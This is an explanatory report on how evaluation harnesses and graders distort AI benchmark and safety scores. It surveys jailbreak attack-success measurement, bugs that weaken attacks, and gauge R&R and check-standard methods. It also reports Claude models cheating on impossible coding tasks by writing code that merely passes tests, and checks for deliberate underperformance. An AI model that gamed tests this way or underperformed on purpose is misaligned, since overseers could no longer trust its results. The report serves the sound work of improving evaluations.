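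A refusal lowers the score on a test of dangerous capability just as a lost answer does, even if the harness works perfectly. Anthropic found that its biological tests were prone to this, so it also ran them on a version of Mythos Preview without the training to refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded a sample of 1,000 transcripts for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance, and a researcher reviewed the twenty that it flagged. The model had refused immediately in one of these, and in five it had refused only after submitting an answer, which did not affect the score. Two were flagged because the grader had seen only part of a long transcript. The review is reassuring about refusals the grader could recognise, but it would not have found any that the grader missed.

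Empty output can also make a model look dangerous. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites a jailbreak study by Huang and colleagues in which the judge labelled some replies harmful although they contained only an end marker or a placeholder for unknown text. Huang and colleagues noticed the problem and filtered out these replies.

### Reply length and attack success

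Early jailbreak studies often used substring matching to judge attacks. The harness searched each reply for typical refusal phrases and counted the attack as a success if it found none. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that with this method, the number of tokens a model generated could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. Earlier studies had not standardized this number, so their success rates were not meaningfully comparable.

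The measured rate fell as replies grew longer, probably because a longer reply is more likely to contain a refusal phrase. A short limit on reply length therefore made models look more dangerous, whereas on a capability test it would have made them look weaker.

Mazeika and colleagues set the length of generated replies at 512 tokens for every model and trained a version of Llama 2 13B to judge the replies in place of the phrase search. They also found that many older judges did badly on three difficult kinds of reply: refusals followed by compliance, harmless paragraphs, and harmful text that answered a different request.

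Later work has focused on the judges. JudgeZoo, a companion to *AdversariaLLM*, reproduces 13 judges from earlier studies, including HarmBench's, and warns users when their settings differ from the originals. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that the effect of length comes from judges making different errors on short and long replies. If so, giving a terse model and a wordy one the same token limit does not make their comparison fair.

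A limit of 512 tokens is also too low for many reasoning models, as Qwen3-8B's unfinished replies on GSM8K showed. On a jailbreak test, a judge that looks for harmful content might see only the beginning of the model's reasoning, which would make the model look safer than it is.

### Bugs that weaken the attack

Unlike most capability tests, a resistance test relies on software that carries out an attack. If that software is faulty, the attack fails more often, and the test counts those failures as the model's resistance.

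*AdversariaLLM* lists several such faults in widely used code. Some models came with the wrong chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Others had incorrect end-of-turn markers or cut long inputs at the wrong length. Fixing these and related faults in how the software splits text into tokens made the same attack succeed up to 28% more often on the same model and dataset. That maximum applies only to some models and reflects several fixes together, so it does not show how much a wrong template matters alone.

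One of the faults had the opposite effect and made models look more dangerous than they are. Some attacks search directly for token sequences that make a model comply, but users can't produce every such sequence by typing text. Older toolboxes checked the added text separately and missed cases where its first or last characters merged with the text next to it. In 3,000 runs with 750,000 candidate attacks, a check of the whole conversation rejected 2% more candidates and affected 94% of the runs. An attack that relies on a sequence no user could type may succeed in the laboratory, but it can't be carried out through an ordinary chat service.

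Running prompts in batches to save time introduced another error. With a common method for batching prompts of different lengths, only 19% of Llama 3.1 8B's 256-token replies matched the ones it gave when prompts were run one at a time. A corrected method raised this to 71%. The changed replies need not be more or less harmful on average, but they make individual results hard to reproduce.

### Refusals that a grader took for compliance

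Even a judge that is equally accurate on two models can favour one of them. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected attack success rate as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, α is 50% for both models and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On the first model, it recognises 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, giving a measured rate of 46%. On the second, the figures are 90% and 30%, and the measured rate is 60%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge.

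False alarms matter most for very safe models. If only 1% of attacks succeed, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% reports an attack success rate of 5.9%, and about 85% of the successes it records are false positives.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI (2025) used a version of StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, with 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each. An automatic grader scored the harmfulness of each reply. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did slightly worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reading a large selection of the failures, however, OpenAI concluded that grader errors explained most of the gap.

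The grader tended to miss refusals that were not blunt. In one example, a landlord wanted a professional-sounding way to turn away families and disabled people, and the prompt forbade apologies and common refusal words. Sonnet 4 declined explicitly and then listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants, which the grader counted as resistance. Opus 4 went straight to the lawful criteria and explained that they must apply equally to everyone, but the grader counted this as a failure. The grader made such errors with every model, but more often with the two Claude models.

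The main metric probably made the errors more visible. It averages only the 10% of attempts whose replies the grader scored as most harmful, so false alarms are concentrated there. Suppose a model resists all 1,200 attempts, but the grader gives 36 of the replies (3%) the worst score, 0, and the rest the best score, 1. The average over all attempts would be 0.97, but the average over the worst-scored 120 would be 84/120 = 0.70.

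In its summary, OpenAI rates the Claude models on par with o3 after allowing for grader errors. This is a slightly stronger claim than saying that the errors explain most of the gap. OpenAI gives no corrected scores, so readers cannot check either claim, but its conclusion is more credible because it favours a competitor. The grader also made mistakes on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but those models had so many real failures that they still clearly did worse.

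Reading the replies showed that the Claude models resisted some harmful requests in less widely used languages, apparently because they did not understand the requests. A better grader would not correct this apparent safety, and a later model with better language skills could lose it.

### Corrected results in system cards

OpenAI found its grader's errors before publishing, but some mistakes in safety results are found only after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 describes an evaluation called Claude Code Impossible Tasks. Each task contains a hidden obstacle, such as a bug in the tests, that makes an honest solution impossible. The model should report the problem, but it can cheat by writing code that merely passes the tests. Anthropic measured how often models cheated, first with minimal instructions and then with an "anti-hack" prompt that told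 them not to.

| Model and prompt | Original, May 2025 | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4, minimal instructions | 47% | 51% |
| Opus 4, anti-hack prompt | 5% | 19% |
| Sonnet 4, minimal instructions | 45% | 51% |
| Sonnet 4, anti-hack prompt | 10% | 7% |

Anthropic first published the corrected figures in the *Claude 4.1 System Card* on August 5, 2025, and updated the original card on September 2. In a footnote, Anthropic attributes the changes under minimal instructions to a larger sample, but for the anti-hack prompt it mentions only "an error" in the original number for Opus 4. Because the footnote doesn't give the cause of the error, outsiders cannot tell whether the fault was in the harness, the grader or the preparation of the table.

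The correction reversed the order of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Opus 4 had seemed to respond best to the anti-hack prompt, with a ninefold drop in cheating, but the corrected drop is 2.7-fold, compared with 7.3-fold for Sonnet 4. Anthropic did not update the caption, which still describes Opus 4 as the best performer with the prompt and possibly the more steerable model.

The Claude 4.1 card also corrects two of the five scores on a test of dangerous biological capability. Its footnote doesn't give the size or cause of the error.

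A wrong label can reverse a result even if every number is right. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic tested whether models that reject a false premise when asked about it directly will accept it when a question assumes it. The plot's caption reads "Dishonesty rate", and Mythos Preview has the highest bar, at 80.0%. A reader suspected that the plot showed honesty instead. The card's text supports this, since it describes Mythos Preview as the most consistent model and the most likely to push back. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online guide to the card, also treats the 80.0% as an honesty rate, compared with 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Haiku 4.5.

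The same reader noticed a similar conflict in a plot of how often models invent missing tools or context. Mythos Preview appears to have the highest hallucination rate in the plot but the lowest in the text. Both captions remained in the April 8, 2026 version.

Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the labels on figures in three sections, changing "Mythos" to "Fable", according to the card's changelog. Fable 5 has safeguards that Mythos 5 lacks, so mislabeling a safety figure could attribute one model's protections to the other.

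### When attack success rates are comparable

Comparing attack success rates from different studies is also a problem, because the rates may not measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

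Huang and colleagues' study fails the first condition. They reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack and 31% for an older one on the same Llama 2 model. Their attack generated 392 replies to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while the older attack got a single reply. If a harmful reply has a 1% chance on each independent try, the chance of at least one in 392 is

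1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%

so the difference in the number of tries could account for much of the gap.

Chu and colleagues sent 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B once each and reported a success rate of 31%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks they tested reached 88%. To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same undisguised requests 50 times each at a high temperature, and at least one reply counted as harmful for 83% of them. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable, but a new jailbreak clearly needs to beat simple repetition before anyone calls it effective. A caching fault that reused the first reply to each request would hide the effect of repetition and make the model look much safer.

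These experiments used Llama 2 models from 2023, and the effects may be smaller in current models. The arithmetic still applies to any model with some chance of a harmful reply on each try.

The requests themselves can fail the second condition. Chu and colleagues included a category for political activities that OpenAI's policy prohibits. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with the category's ten requests would clearly break the policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The evaluation then counts a helpful answer to an acceptable request as a successful attack.

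To make rates comparable, researchers need to agree on what counts as harmful, which requests to use, what the attacker can do, and how many tries each request gets. They also need to measure the judge's errors separately for each model and type of attack. If they know those errors, they can rearrange the earlier formula to estimate the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the first model in the earlier example, this gives (46% − 16%)/(76% − 16%) = 50%, as it should. The estimate becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close together, because the judge then barely distinguishes success from failure.

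Chouldechova and colleagues do not object to red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. A single confirmed harmful reply proves that a weakness exists, whatever the success rate. But they warn that researchers often cannot repair a faulty comparison unless the original study logged its data in great detail. They had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs were not enough.

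## Gauge R&R studies: separating model differences from harness variation

A gap between two models' scores can come from the models, from the harness or from chance in a single run. Manufacturers face the same problem when they measure parts, and they use gauge R&R (repeatability and reproducibility) studies to estimate how much of the variation in their readings comes from the measurement process.

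### From parts and operators to models and harnesses

JMP's *About the Gauge R&R Method* (2026), a guide from a maker of statistics software, describes the factory study. An engineer collects a random sample of parts that covers the range of sizes the process produces. Several operators, also chosen at random, measure each part several times. The spread in one operator's readings of the same part shows the repeatability. If some operators read higher than others on average, the problem is reproducibility. Two operators can also agree on most parts and disagree on a few, perhaps because one holds the gauge badly on curved surfaces. JMP calls this the interaction between operator and part and counts it under reproducibility.

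In a gauge R&R study of an AI benchmark, the models are the parts, the harnesses are the operators, and reruns are the repeats. Every harness runs every model several times on the same questions. To study one stage of a harness, such as grading, evaluators can keep everything else fixed and use different graders as the operators.

Each score is then a sum of five terms:

score = μ + M + H + MH + E

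Here μ is the overall average, M is how far the model is above or below it, and H is how much the harness raises or lowers every model's score. MH is the extra gain or loss of one particular model under one particular harness, and E is the change from one run to the next. Statisticians call this a crossed random-effects model. It is crossed because every model meets every harness, and its effects are random because the analysis treats each one as a draw from a wider population. If the draws are independent, their variances add:

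total variance = V(M) + V(H) + V(MH) + V(E)

The last three terms together are the measurement variance, or the "gauge R&R". To estimate them, analysis of variance computes a mean square (MS) for each source, which reflects how widely the relevant averages spread. With p models, h harnesses and r runs of each combination,

V(E) = MS(E)

V(MH) = (MS(MH) − MS(E)) / r

V(H) = (MS(H) − MS(MH)) / (p × r)

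V(M) = (MS(M) − MS(MH)) / (h × r)

The subtractions are necessary because noise also increases the spread of the averages. Without repeated runs, the study has no MS(E) and so cannot separate the interaction from chance.

### A worked example

Suppose three harnesses each run ten models three times, and the analysis gives the following variances in squared percentage points. The numbers are invented.

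| Source | Variance | Contribution | Study variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between models | 60 | 62.5% | 79% |
| Between harnesses | 9 | 9.4% | 31% |
| Model-by-harness interaction | 25 | 26.0% | 51% |
| Repeats | 2 | 2.1% | 14% |
| All measurement (last three sources) | 36 | 37.5% | 61% |
| Total | 96 | 100% | 100% |

Percent contribution is a source's share of the total variance. Percent study variation is the source's standard deviation divided by the total standard deviation, so for measurement it is √(36/96), or 61%. Standard deviations do not add, so the separate sources in the last column sum to more than 100%.

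A third figure, the number of distinct categories, estimates how many groups of parts the instrument can tell apart:

categories = 1.41 × √(V(M) / measurement variance) = 1.41 × √(60/36) = 1.8

Engineers round this down to 1, which means the harnesses cannot reliably sort these ten models into even two groups, better and worse.

The usual thresholds come from the Automotive Industry Action Group's manual *Measurement Systems Analysis* (4th edition, 2010). An instrument is generally acceptable if measurement accounts for less than 10% of study variation, and may be acceptable for some uses between 10% and 30%. Above 30%, it needs improvement. It should also distinguish at least five categories. The example fails both tests by a wide margin. Its measurement variance would have to fall from 36 to 4.8 to reach five categories.

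These thresholds were meant for car parts, and there is no particular reason 30% should be the right limit for a benchmark. The percentages also depend on which models are included. If the evaluators added some very weak models and V(M) rose to 240, measurement would contribute only 13% of the variance, even though the harnesses had not changed. The models in the study should therefore differ about as much as the ones people want to compare.

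### Why a large interaction points to a fault

When two models run on the same harness, H cancels out of the difference between their scores, but the interaction, MH, does not. In the example, the difference between two single runs has an error variance of 2 × (25 + 2) = 54, or a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Unlimited reruns would only lower the standard deviation to 7.1 points, because they average out E but not MH.

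Many of the failures in earlier sections affected some models and spared others, and this produces an interaction. Suppose that a fault takes d points from one model under one harness and affects nothing else. On average it adds nothing to the estimates of V(M) and V(H), and it adds

d² / (p × h)

to the estimate of V(MH). With ten models and three harnesses, a loss of 27 points in one of the 30 combinations is enough to produce the 25 in the table. When a stop sequence reduced Qwen3.6 from 85.9% to zero on RedSage-Bench, it left the other nine models alone. If one of three harnesses had contained that fault, it would have added about 246.

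To find the affected combination, evaluators can calculate what is left of each average score after they remove the model's and the harness's own effects:

residual = combination average − model average − harness average + overall average

If one model loses 27 points under one of three harnesses, the residual is about −16 for that combination and +8 for the same model under each of the other two. With only two harnesses, the model's two residuals would be equal and opposite, so the study would identify the affected model but not the faulty harness.

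A large interaction between model and harness does not prove that the harness has a bug. Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench far more than Sonnet 4's, and the developers think some models may work better with that scaffold. Someone still has to read the replies behind the largest residuals to check whether a bug caused them.

### Right-or-wrong answers

A score over several hundred questions behaves enough like a length or a weight for the method above to work. But the score can stay the same while individual answers change, as when a harness loses ten right answers and gains ten others. To study individual answers, evaluators need a statistical model for binary data.

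Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, uses a logistic model with random effects. It describes the log-odds of a right answer, ln(P/(1 − P)), as

log-odds = ability of the model − difficulty of the question + interaction between the two

Harness effects enter as further terms, each with its own variance. Even if P, the probability of a correct answer, were known exactly, a single answer would still vary by chance with a variance of P(1 − P), which is largest for questions that a model gets right half the time. With only one answer per combination, that chance variation cannot be separated from the interaction, so repeats are just as necessary here.

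Variance percentages from a logistic model are not comparable with those in the worked example. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports an analysis of safety verdicts, 94% of which were "safe". One interaction made up 44% of the variance in an ordinary linear model and 87% in a logistic model of the same verdicts. The sources of variance ranked in the same order in both models, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact shares. A factory threshold such as 30% also has no clear meaning on the log-odds scale.

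Agreement statistics are simpler. If two graders mark the same replies, Cohen's kappa compares the share on which they agree (p_o) with the share expected by chance (p_e):

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives an example of why correcting for chance agreement matters. If both graders use one label 95% of the time, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of replies by chance. An observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of −0.05, slightly worse than guessing. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction but works with any number of graders and with missing marks. Missing marks can hide harness failures, though, because alpha excludes them. If invalid responses count as missing, a harness that fails to read half the replies can still show excellent agreement on the rest. Counting "invalid" as a separate verdict avoids this.

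### Generalizability theory

Educational researchers developed a broader version of the same idea. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, treats an exam result as a sample from all the questions, examiners and days that could have produced it. A G-study estimates the variance components, as a gauge R&R study does. A D-study (for "decision") then uses them to work out how precise other designs would be. For ranking models, the main result is the generalizability coefficient:

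G = V(M) / (V(M) + V(MH)/n_h + V(E)/(n_h × n_r))

Here n_h is the number of harnesses and n_r the number of runs on each. V(H) is absent because it does not affect the ranking. With the numbers from the example:

| Design | G |
| --- | --- |
| One harness, one run | 0.69 |
| One harness, unlimited runs | 0.71 |
| Two harnesses, one run each | 0.82 |

A common minimum is 0.8. Adding one more harness is enough to reach it here, but no number of reruns on a single harness is. A fuller model would also include the questions as a source of variation, since a different set would have given different scores.

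### Graders as the operators

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) is the AI study closest to this design. It covers 42 "systems" (14 models, each with three prompt configurations). Nine AI judges scored each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from three public benchmarks and a set that Anand had screened, and the full study contains about 350,000 judgments.

In this design, the system-by-judge interaction corresponds to MH. It reflects judges that favour different systems, and asking more questions does not reduce it. With a single judge, G therefore has a ceiling of

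V(system) / (V(system) + V(system-by-judge))

On questions from MT-Bench, a test of chatbot conversation, the ceiling was 0.60, and reaching 0.8 with 30 questions would have taken 25 judges. But the panel included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. With only the six current judges, the ceiling rose to 0.798 and the number of judges needed fell to five. On the other three question sets, those six judges had ceilings between 0.83 and 0.93.

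Changing the instructions required fewer resources than adding judges. When Anand replaced a generic rubric with MT-Bench's template, 10-point scale and reference answers, the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3 in a matched comparison. Asking judges to pick the better of two answers instead of giving a score raised the ceiling to 0.986, although that experiment had only 11 systems.

The study itself had two silent failures. The service that passed requests to the judges returned a stored reply for 99.8% of the repeats, as with the cached answers described earlier, so V(E) came out as zero until Anand noticed the duplicate response identifiers. Some reasoning models returned empty verdicts because their token limit left room for a score but not for the reasoning before it.

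Messing's Total Evaluation Error framework covers more sources of variation but is meant to answer a different question. In its safety experiment, three judges classified 141 replies under five wordings of the instructions and three temperatures, with eight repeats of each combination. The 50,760 calls cost about $12. The largest source of variance, at 43.9%, was the interaction between reply and judge, meaning that the judges disagreed about which replies were safe. Wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%.

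The parts in this study are the 141 items, each one model's reply to one prompt, so the 43.9% does not show whether a judge favours particular models. Messing notes that the framework does not capture interactions between the tested model and the judge. The framework is better suited to estimating the error in a single average. On MMLU, the usual standard error was 57% too small because it left out variation from the choice of prompt and model. Using a D-study to allocate a fixed budget, first to more questions and then to more prompts, halved the error compared with using one prompt.

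Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, adapt gauge R&R to individual verdicts. They model the log-odds of each judge's preference as a combination of effects from the item, the judge and deliberate changes such as swapping the order of two answers. They use the model to calculate a risk score for each majority verdict without knowing the right answer. On human preference data from Chatbot Arena, a panel of 17 judges was wrong on 34% of all items and 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk scores. The scores can help evaluators choose which verdicts to check by hand, but the error rate in the low-risk half is still high.

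### What happens when nothing changes

Other studies measure only repeatability. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024), an early example, varied only a judge's random seed. Haldar and Hockenmaier had three models each judge the same texts three times with identical prompts and settings, then computed Krippendorff's alpha to measure each judge's agreement with itself. An alpha of 0.8 is a common minimum for reliability.

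| Judge | Factual errors in summaries | MT-Bench conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. Switching off random sampling removes this variation but did not make the judges more accurate. On the summaries, Qwen3 scored 79.2% without sampling, 79.4% in an average run with sampling, and 80.6% by majority vote over three runs.

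Such disagreements partly cancel in an average. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o Mini judge 200 replies per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which is narrow compared with the range of scores but similar to the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

The tested models also vary between runs. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models with 20 random seeds each on three sets of maths problems. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points, with the most variation on AIME'24, which has 30 questions, and AMC'23, which has 40. The upper figure is probably a range between runs, because the standard deviation of a score over 30 independent answers cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or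 9.1 points. Their results table mostly shows standard deviations of 3 to 8 points on AIME'24, which still makes a 5-point gap in a single run weak evidence of a difference between models. When they repeated published comparisons with ten seeds, most of the models that others had trained from a small DeepSeek model using reinforcement learning showed no significant improvement over it.

A model name on a shared server may not refer to a stable instrument. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to use an AI judge to track how well another model's solution was going, and they set reliability requirements in advance. Repeated rankings within the same session had to correlate at 0.90 or above but reached only 0.40. In a second campaign, identical requests sent a day later had to agree at 0.99 or above but reached 0.78. A follow-up found nearly the same agreement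 on the same day (0.805) as across days (0.800), so the day's delay was not the cause.

Part of the problem was the choice of "parts", the solutions that the judge had to rank. Some were so similar that the differences between their scores were seven orders of magnitude smaller than the judge's noise, so no judge of this kind could have met the requirement. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of their nearly 53,000 requests would have shown this before they set the thresholds.

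### Software as the operator

Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, varied the software that loads a model and generates its replies. They ran three small models through five such programs on six benchmarks, under four sets of generation settings. With random sampling switched off, the average change in score from the reference program, in percentage points, was:

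| Model | LangChain | vLLM | Ollama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.9 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The results show an interaction between model and harness. vLLM matches the reference for Llama and Gemma but not for Qwen, while LangChain mainly affects Llama because of how it handles prompts. A developer who checked vLLM only with Gemma would have concluded that it was safe to use. More individual answers also flipped between right and wrong than the average scores suggest, including up to 48% of Llama's answers on one benchmark.

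When each program used its own default settings, the variance between programs was 0.00190 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.00074 under fixed settings without sampling. Masoudian and colleagues conclude that the software itself causes about 39% of the variation that users see, though they caution that the sources of variation may not be additive. Much of the rest probably comes from truncation. The default reply limit is 16 tokens in vLLM and 20 in the three Hugging Face set-ups, while Ollama has none. Setting the limit to 256 tokens everywhere and leaving the other defaults in place reduced the variance by 38%, to 0.00118.

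No published work appears to have run a full gauge R&R study on complete harnesses, with several models, several harnesses and repeats of every combination. Zhu and Zhang looked for earlier uses of this kind of discipline in setting AI evaluation thresholds and found none. Masoudian and colleagues varied one layer of the harness and, in the setting without sampling, ran each combination only once. Berriche and colleagues ran ten models through each of two pipelines in their cybersecurity audit, but did not measure how much scores vary between reruns.

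Hochlehnert and colleagues ran something close to a small gauge R&R study. They tested two models on AIME'24 through two harnesses, lighteval and evalchemy, with three seeds each. The DeepSeek model scored 26.6% on both, while S1.1-7B scored 22.2% on one and 17.7% on the other. The estimated interaction between model and harness is therefore 4.5 points, with a standard error of about 4.7 points based on the standard deviations between seeds reported for those models elsewhere in the paper (4.8 and 3.2 points). This result is compatible with no interaction, and a useful study would need many more seeds or a longer benchmark.

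### Faults that a gauge study misses

A gauge R&R study measures precision, not accuracy or bias, as Statistics By Jim's *What is Gage R&R?* points out. If every harness has the same deterministic fault, their scores agree and the fault adds nothing to the measurement variance. This can easily happen when harnesses share code. The harness that cut off decimals on DROP closely followed the benchmark's official code, so a second harness built from that code would probably have made the same mistake.

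A shared fault can even improve the result. Suppose all three harnesses in the worked example have a token limit that is too low for some models. Those models fall behind, and V(M) rises from 60 to 100. The measurement variance is still 36, but its contribution drops from 37.5% to 26%, because the effect of the token limit is included in V(M) as if it were a real difference between models.

The same applies to judges. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that a judge that always prefers the first of two answers can be perfectly reliable, and that several judges can share the preference. Messing warns that averaging over more judges reduces variance but leaves such a bias intact. Evaluators can expose a suspected bias by varying its suspected cause between the arms of the study. Anand's judges saw every pair of answers in both orders, and the same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer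 came first. Doubling the token limit in one harness would expose truncation in the same way, but this method works only for faults that someone has thought of.

### What it costs

The study in the worked example needs 10 × 3 × 3 = 90 benchmark runs. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, that is 17,820 replies. A study of this size is affordable when the answers are short but expensive when agents work for hours on each task.

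Three harnesses are also too few to measure V(H) well. If the study estimates it at 9, the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1 to roughly 450. The interaction estimate is much more precise, with an interval from about 14 to 55, because it draws on all 30 combinations. The imprecision in V(H) is tolerable when the purpose is to find faults that reorder models. Harnesses are also not a random sample from a population. Messing treats the choice of judge model as fixed for this reason, and a cautious reader would apply the results of any such study only to the harnesses in it.

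Regrading stored replies cuts the number of runs from 90 to 30. The evaluators run each of the ten models three times through one harness, then pass all 5,940 replies through three extractors or graders. A project that has already saved its replies needs no new runs. Regrading is also more sensitive because it isolates the effect of the grader. One pass is enough for a grader that is ordinary code, but an AI judge needs to grade the replies more than once.

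This design would have exposed the disagreement between RedSage-Bench's three scoring rules, under which Primus-Merged scored anywhere from 0.3% to 80.0%. It cannot detect faults from earlier stages, such as a wrong template, a lost setting or a faulty stop sequence. Evaluators could cover those stages by also running a few models through a second complete harness, choosing models that differ in developer, answer style and length of reasoning.

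A small pilot can show where to spend money by identifying the largest source of variance, which is all Messing's cheapest version is meant to do. It uses 30 questions, two prompts and three repeats, for a total of 180 calls costing less than a dollar. It has only one judge, so estimating how judges interact with the items requires a second judge on at least some of them. Beyond a certain size, more data adds little precision. In the safety experiment, three prompts and three judges without repeats would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single prompt and judge. The full design costs 120 times as much and would reduce it by only another 3%.

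## Check standards: running cases whose result is already known

A gauge R&R study compares harnesses only with one another, so it misses any error they all share. To find such errors, evaluators can run cases whose correct result they already know. Measurement laboratories do something similar with check standards and reference materials.

### Check standards and reference materials

A laboratory that measures different objects every day can easily overlook a change in its instrument, because the readings would have differed anyway. So it keeps one stable object, the check standard, and measures it at regular intervals. NIST's *Measurement Process Characterization*, a chapter of its statistics handbook, treats these readings as substitutes for the repeat measurements that the laboratory has no time to make on its ordinary test items. The check standard should closely resemble those items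 and, if possible, be one of them.

The laboratory doesn't need to know a check standard's true value to detect a change in its measurements. Suppose the owner of the bathroom scale that reads 3 pounds too high weighs the same dumbbell every Monday. If the reading jumps from its usual 23 pounds to 26, the scale has changed. But the owner can discover the constant 3-pound bias only by knowing that the dumbbell weighs 20 pounds. A certified reference material comes with such a value. NIST warns that without one, controlling a badly calibrated process guarantees only that its measurements are comparable with each other.

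The meaning of "check standard" varies. ASTM, another standards organisation, uses the term only for a material with an accepted reference value. That value can come from theory, a national institute's experiments or the consensus of a scientific group. In its *Revision of D6299-22e1 Standard Practice for Applying Statistical Quality Assurance*, ASTM prefers consensus values from a varied group of organisations, because laboratories with the same parent organisation may share a bias.

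### Four kinds of known case for a harness

| Known case | Expected result | Stages it tests | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored outputs with human-verified grades | The same grades | Extraction, grading, aggregation | Faults in prompts and inference |
| A pinned open-weight model on fixed questions | The usual score, within normal variation | All stages, as configured for that model | Faults present since the first run |
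| A reference solution and an empty agent | A pass and a fail | Task environment, grading, aggregation | Faults in prompts and inference |
| Correct answers in many formats | A pass for each | Extraction, grading | Formats nobody thought of |

**Stored outputs** have human grades as reference values, so they can reveal a bias present from the start if the grades are correct. In one case in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a corrupted label led an automated optimizer to delete correct compliance rules from a prompt. The paper acknowledges a different weakness in its code-quality benchmark, where people scored only 15 of the 54 repositories and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the rest.

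A **pinned model** is one whose weights the evaluators have downloaded and keep unchanged. It is a check standard in NIST's sense, since nobody knows its true score. Models on a company's servers are less suitable because the company can change them. But running a model on the evaluators' own machine does not test the connection to a company's service, so it would have missed the reasoning setting that OpenRouter failed to pass on to Amazon.

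A grader should be tested with both **the reference solution and the empty agent**, because one that passes everything would still accept the reference solution, and one that fails everything would still reject the empty agent. *FACET* (2026), a system that generates command-line tasks, runs both tests on every task. It first requires a score of 0 with no solution, then a score of 1 with the reference solution, using a separate clean environment for each. If a task fails, the system repairs it and tries again, up to five times, and it keeps only tasks that pass both.

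**Answers in many formats** test whether the extractor and grader accept harmless variation. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) used thirteen formats that differed in punctuation and markup. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) extends the idea to whole solutions. Its test-writing instructions require each test to accept an expert's correct solution that uses a different method, and to reject an empty file, wrong data or a hard-coded dummy answer.

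### An empty agent that beat GPT-4o

The best-known fault of this kind is in tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the airline's rules forbid it. The agent should refuse, and the grader checks that the database is unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent returning only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, where an agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35%, and 6% of the retail tasks.

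Zhu and colleagues describe this as overestimating performance by 38%. That is accurate for the empty agent, but a real agent that reads the rules and refuses has earned its pass. For a harness, the more serious consequence is that lost replies become almost invisible. If a fault empties a share t of the GPT-4o agent's runs at random, its expected score is

0.35 × (1 − t) + 0.38 × t

Losing half of the runs would raise the score from 35% to 36.5%, and losing all of them would raise it to 38%.

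One way to prevent such misreadings is to measure the empty agent's score and put it at zero on the scale. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) does this by replacing every missing prediction with an uninformative answer and rescaling the results:

rescaled score = (score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

Scores can be rescaled by subtracting the baseline and dividing by the ceiling minus the baseline. The baseline is the score for uninformative answers, and the ceiling is the answer key's score when graded against itself. On tau-bench's airline tasks, with a baseline of 38% and a ceiling of 100%, the GPT-4o agent's 35% would become (35 − 38)/(100 − 38), or about −5%. Rescaling exposes the problem, but the grader still has to be fixed separately.

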